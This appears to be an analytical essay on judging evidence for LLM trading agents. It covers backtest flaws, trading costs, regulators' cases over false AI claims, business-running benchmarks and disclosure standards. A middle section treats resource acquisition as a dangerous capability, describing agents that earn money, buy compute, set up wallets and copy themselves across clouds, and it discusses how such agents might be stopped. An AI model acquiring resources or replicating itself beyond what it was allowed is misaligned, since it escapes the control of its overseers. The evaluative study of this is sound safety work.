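Ye, Han and colleagues argue in *The Alpha Illusion* (2026) that the profits researchers report for trading agents do not show that the agents are ready for real money. The blog harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, quotes their conclusion at length. They distinguish four kinds of evidence: a historical backtest, a prototype, a claim that an agent is fit to deploy, and a claim that it can trade by itself. Each needs its own minimum of support. Before returns count as evidence for deployment, a researcher has to rule out several other explanations:

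- the model already knew what happened in the test period;
- the test left out trading costs;
- the sample was too short, or the researcher tried many versions;
- the model fitted a convincing story to past prices;
- the model's built-in preferences happened to suit the period.

Ye and colleagues propose six reporting requirements to help readers tell these apart. Xu and colleagues use a similar set of six to assess 18 studies of trading with language models. The table leaves out studies to which a requirement did not apply.

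| Subject | What a study has to report | Studies that fully did so |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When each kind of information became available, and when the trade followed | 0 of 14 |
| Model memory | The exact model and a training cutoff before the test, or another control | 0 of 16 |
| Choice of assets | The selection rule, its date and the treatment of assets that left the market | 0 of 14 |
| Costs | Commission and at least one other cost of trading or holding | 0 of 14 |
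| Choice of settings | Separate data for choosing settings, or a correction, plus three full runs | 0 of 16 |
| Market conditions | Separate results for at least two defined periods | 4 of 14 |

Most studies met part of a requirement, and Xu and colleagues judged what the studies reported, not whether their results were right. But some of the gaps are serious. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting according to which one earned the most in the test period. FinCon's developers picked only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so what the agent could buy depended partly on news that had not yet been published.

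Costs can change the conclusion even in a careful test. A one-year reproduction of the TradingAgents system had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. By the earlier formula, reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take about 22 years before costs and 83 years after them.

Ye and colleagues also say that three problems would remain after a perfect evaluation. A model's stated confidence is not a probability that anyone can trade on, skill at explaining does not imply skill at executing trades, and a model's preferences can act as hidden factor exposures. These are good reasons to expect an agent to fail, but they shouldn't count as further tests, because a long live record, after costs and adjusted for exposures, would already include their effects.

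The requirements can also conflict. A test across rising and falling markets usually needs years, but one that starts after a new model's training cutoff may cover only a few months, and an agent will probably not keep the same model for years. Models trained only on older text avoid this conflict, but they are not the ones firms want to deploy.

Missing evidence also doesn't show that an agent is bad. Zhang, whose audit found similar gaps in 91 papers, says that none of these gaps shows that language-model trading strategies fail. An owner who refused every unproven agent would miss the good ones. It makes more sense to require stronger evidence when a mistake would cost more. A firm can risk $10,000 on an agent with a thin record and learn from the result, but the same record doesn't justify risking $10 million.

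### Regulators and exaggerated claims

Financial regulators have mostly targeted false claims about what AI does, not real profits credited to the wrong cause. In January 2024 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned the public about trading bots sold with promises of high returns, in an advisory called *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*. Two months later two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over false claims about their use of AI.

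In 2025 the SEC turned to cases about hidden human help. In January it found that Presto Automation had misled investors about an AI that took drive-through orders, most of which still needed a person. In April the SEC and US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors the app's AI completed purchases by itself, when overseas workers were completing them by hand.

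Human help is fairly easy to prove, because somebody has to pay the workers. A trading firm that credits AI for returns that come mostly from rebates may not be saying anything false. US rules require investment advisers that advertise returns before fees to show returns after fees as well, but customers still can't see what another agent would have earned on the same terms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI, and it has offered to support firms that test AI in live markets. Those tests would be a good chance to run a standard agent alongside the new one.

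### Earning money as a test of capability

Tests for dangerous AI abilities often include acquiring resources, because an agent with money can buy computing power and copy itself. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) notes that some tests of self-replication check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. It argues that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability, since an agent can easily exchange cryptocurrency for goods and services. By the definitions used here, that access is part of the agent's position, because a wallet lets an agent hold money but doesn't show whether it can earn any.

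*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets a harder standard, in which an agent pays for its computing and services with what it earns online and copies itself to other cloud platforms. Any test of this has to deduct the agent's computing costs, which published trading results usually leave out.

Vending-Bench 2 measures earnings directly, and all models start on equal terms, as in the trading arenas. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average balance of $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

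Andon Labs published the results of *Make Me a Million-Bench* in December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, without making a sale. One of the other businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503.

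An agent that did nothing would presumably have lost nothing and beaten all 15. A ranking by profit therefore rewarded caution more than business ability. The test was also very short for a new business, which usually spends money on advertising before it has regular customers.

These businesses also started on equal terms, but the amounts they lost depend on what Andon Labs provided and prohibited. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments and web hosting, which an agent without a sponsor would have to get for itself. The rules banned cold outreach, which such an agent could use. The results could therefore overstate or understate what these models would earn without a sponsor.

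Removing every advantage from an agent can be a mistake in a safety test, because evaluators need to know how much the agent could acquire in any position it might realistically reach, including one where a criminal gives it accounts and stolen data. They could report one result with ordinary access, to measure the model's skill, and another with the best access it is likely to get, to measure the danger.

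### When size matters more than source

Someone concerned only with limiting harm could object that the size of an agent's power matters more than its source. A large sale can push prices down whether the seller's money came from good forecasts or from rebates. Unskilled agents can also disrupt a market. In Barton and colleagues' real-money system, which showed no edge in predicting prices, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour on 1 March 2026. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, warned in November 2024 that wide use of the same models and data could make firms' trades more similar.

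This is a good argument when the harm depends on what agents control now. Limits on position size and a way to stop trading quickly are worth having whatever the source of the profits, and a regulator has no time to estimate alpha during a crash.

The source of an agent's earnings matters more for predicting how much it will control later and for deciding how to stop it. Whoever grants a rebate or a data feed can withdraw it, but a model keeps its skill when it moves to another account. Suppose two agents each earn enough to pay for their own computing, and a regulator who looks only at their balances considers them equally dangerous. If one depends on a subsidised account, closing that account will probably end its income. If the other can earn as much on ordinary terms, it can open another account and carry on.

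### What a record should disclose

An outsider can't divide the credit for a result without knowing the terms behind it. A useful record would include at least the following.

| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Fees | The fee or rebate on each trade, and the cost at which the profit would disappear |
| Latency | The time from event to action, divided between the connection and the program |
| Data access | Every feed, whether rivals can buy it, and the model's training cutoff |
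| Subsidies | Rewards, bonus credits, shares in the exchange, and computing that someone else pays for |
| Human help | Who chose the settings, who approved or changed actions, and how many versions they tried |
| Exposures | Holdings over time, and the return from holding similar assets |
| Baseline | What a standard agent earned in the same position over the same dates |

Zhang recommends reporting the trading cost at which a profit disappears, which readers can compare with their own costs. If an agent gains 0.20% before costs on each purchase and subsequent sale combined, it breaks even at a cost of 0.10% a side. For a reader who pays 0.12% a side, the agent would lose money.

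Barton and colleagues show that a company can publish much of this about its own agents. The fee in their futures system changed from 0.045% a side to 0.145% and then 0.055%, so they recalculated profits from different periods at a single rate. They also disclosed how the simulation favoured the agents, graded the strength of their main claims and listed three results they had withdrawn, including an apparent trading edge that came from a timestamp error.

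Firms that compete on speed or data won't want to publish these details, but they could give the full record to a regulator or auditor and publish only the comparison with the baseline. They should also repeat the run where the test allows it, because Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in their random seed, finished an average of 5.2 percentage points apart.

An agent's apparent skill depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Agent Policy-Value Audit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a baseline by counting how often the agent made each type of change, such as moving from cash into shares, and then assigning the same changes to company events at random. In one test on consumer-facing firms, the agent gained 0.152% per event before costs. The random version gained 0.258%, so the agent's choice of events lowered its return by 0.106 percentage points. The same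 agent would have looked skilled if compared with holding cash.
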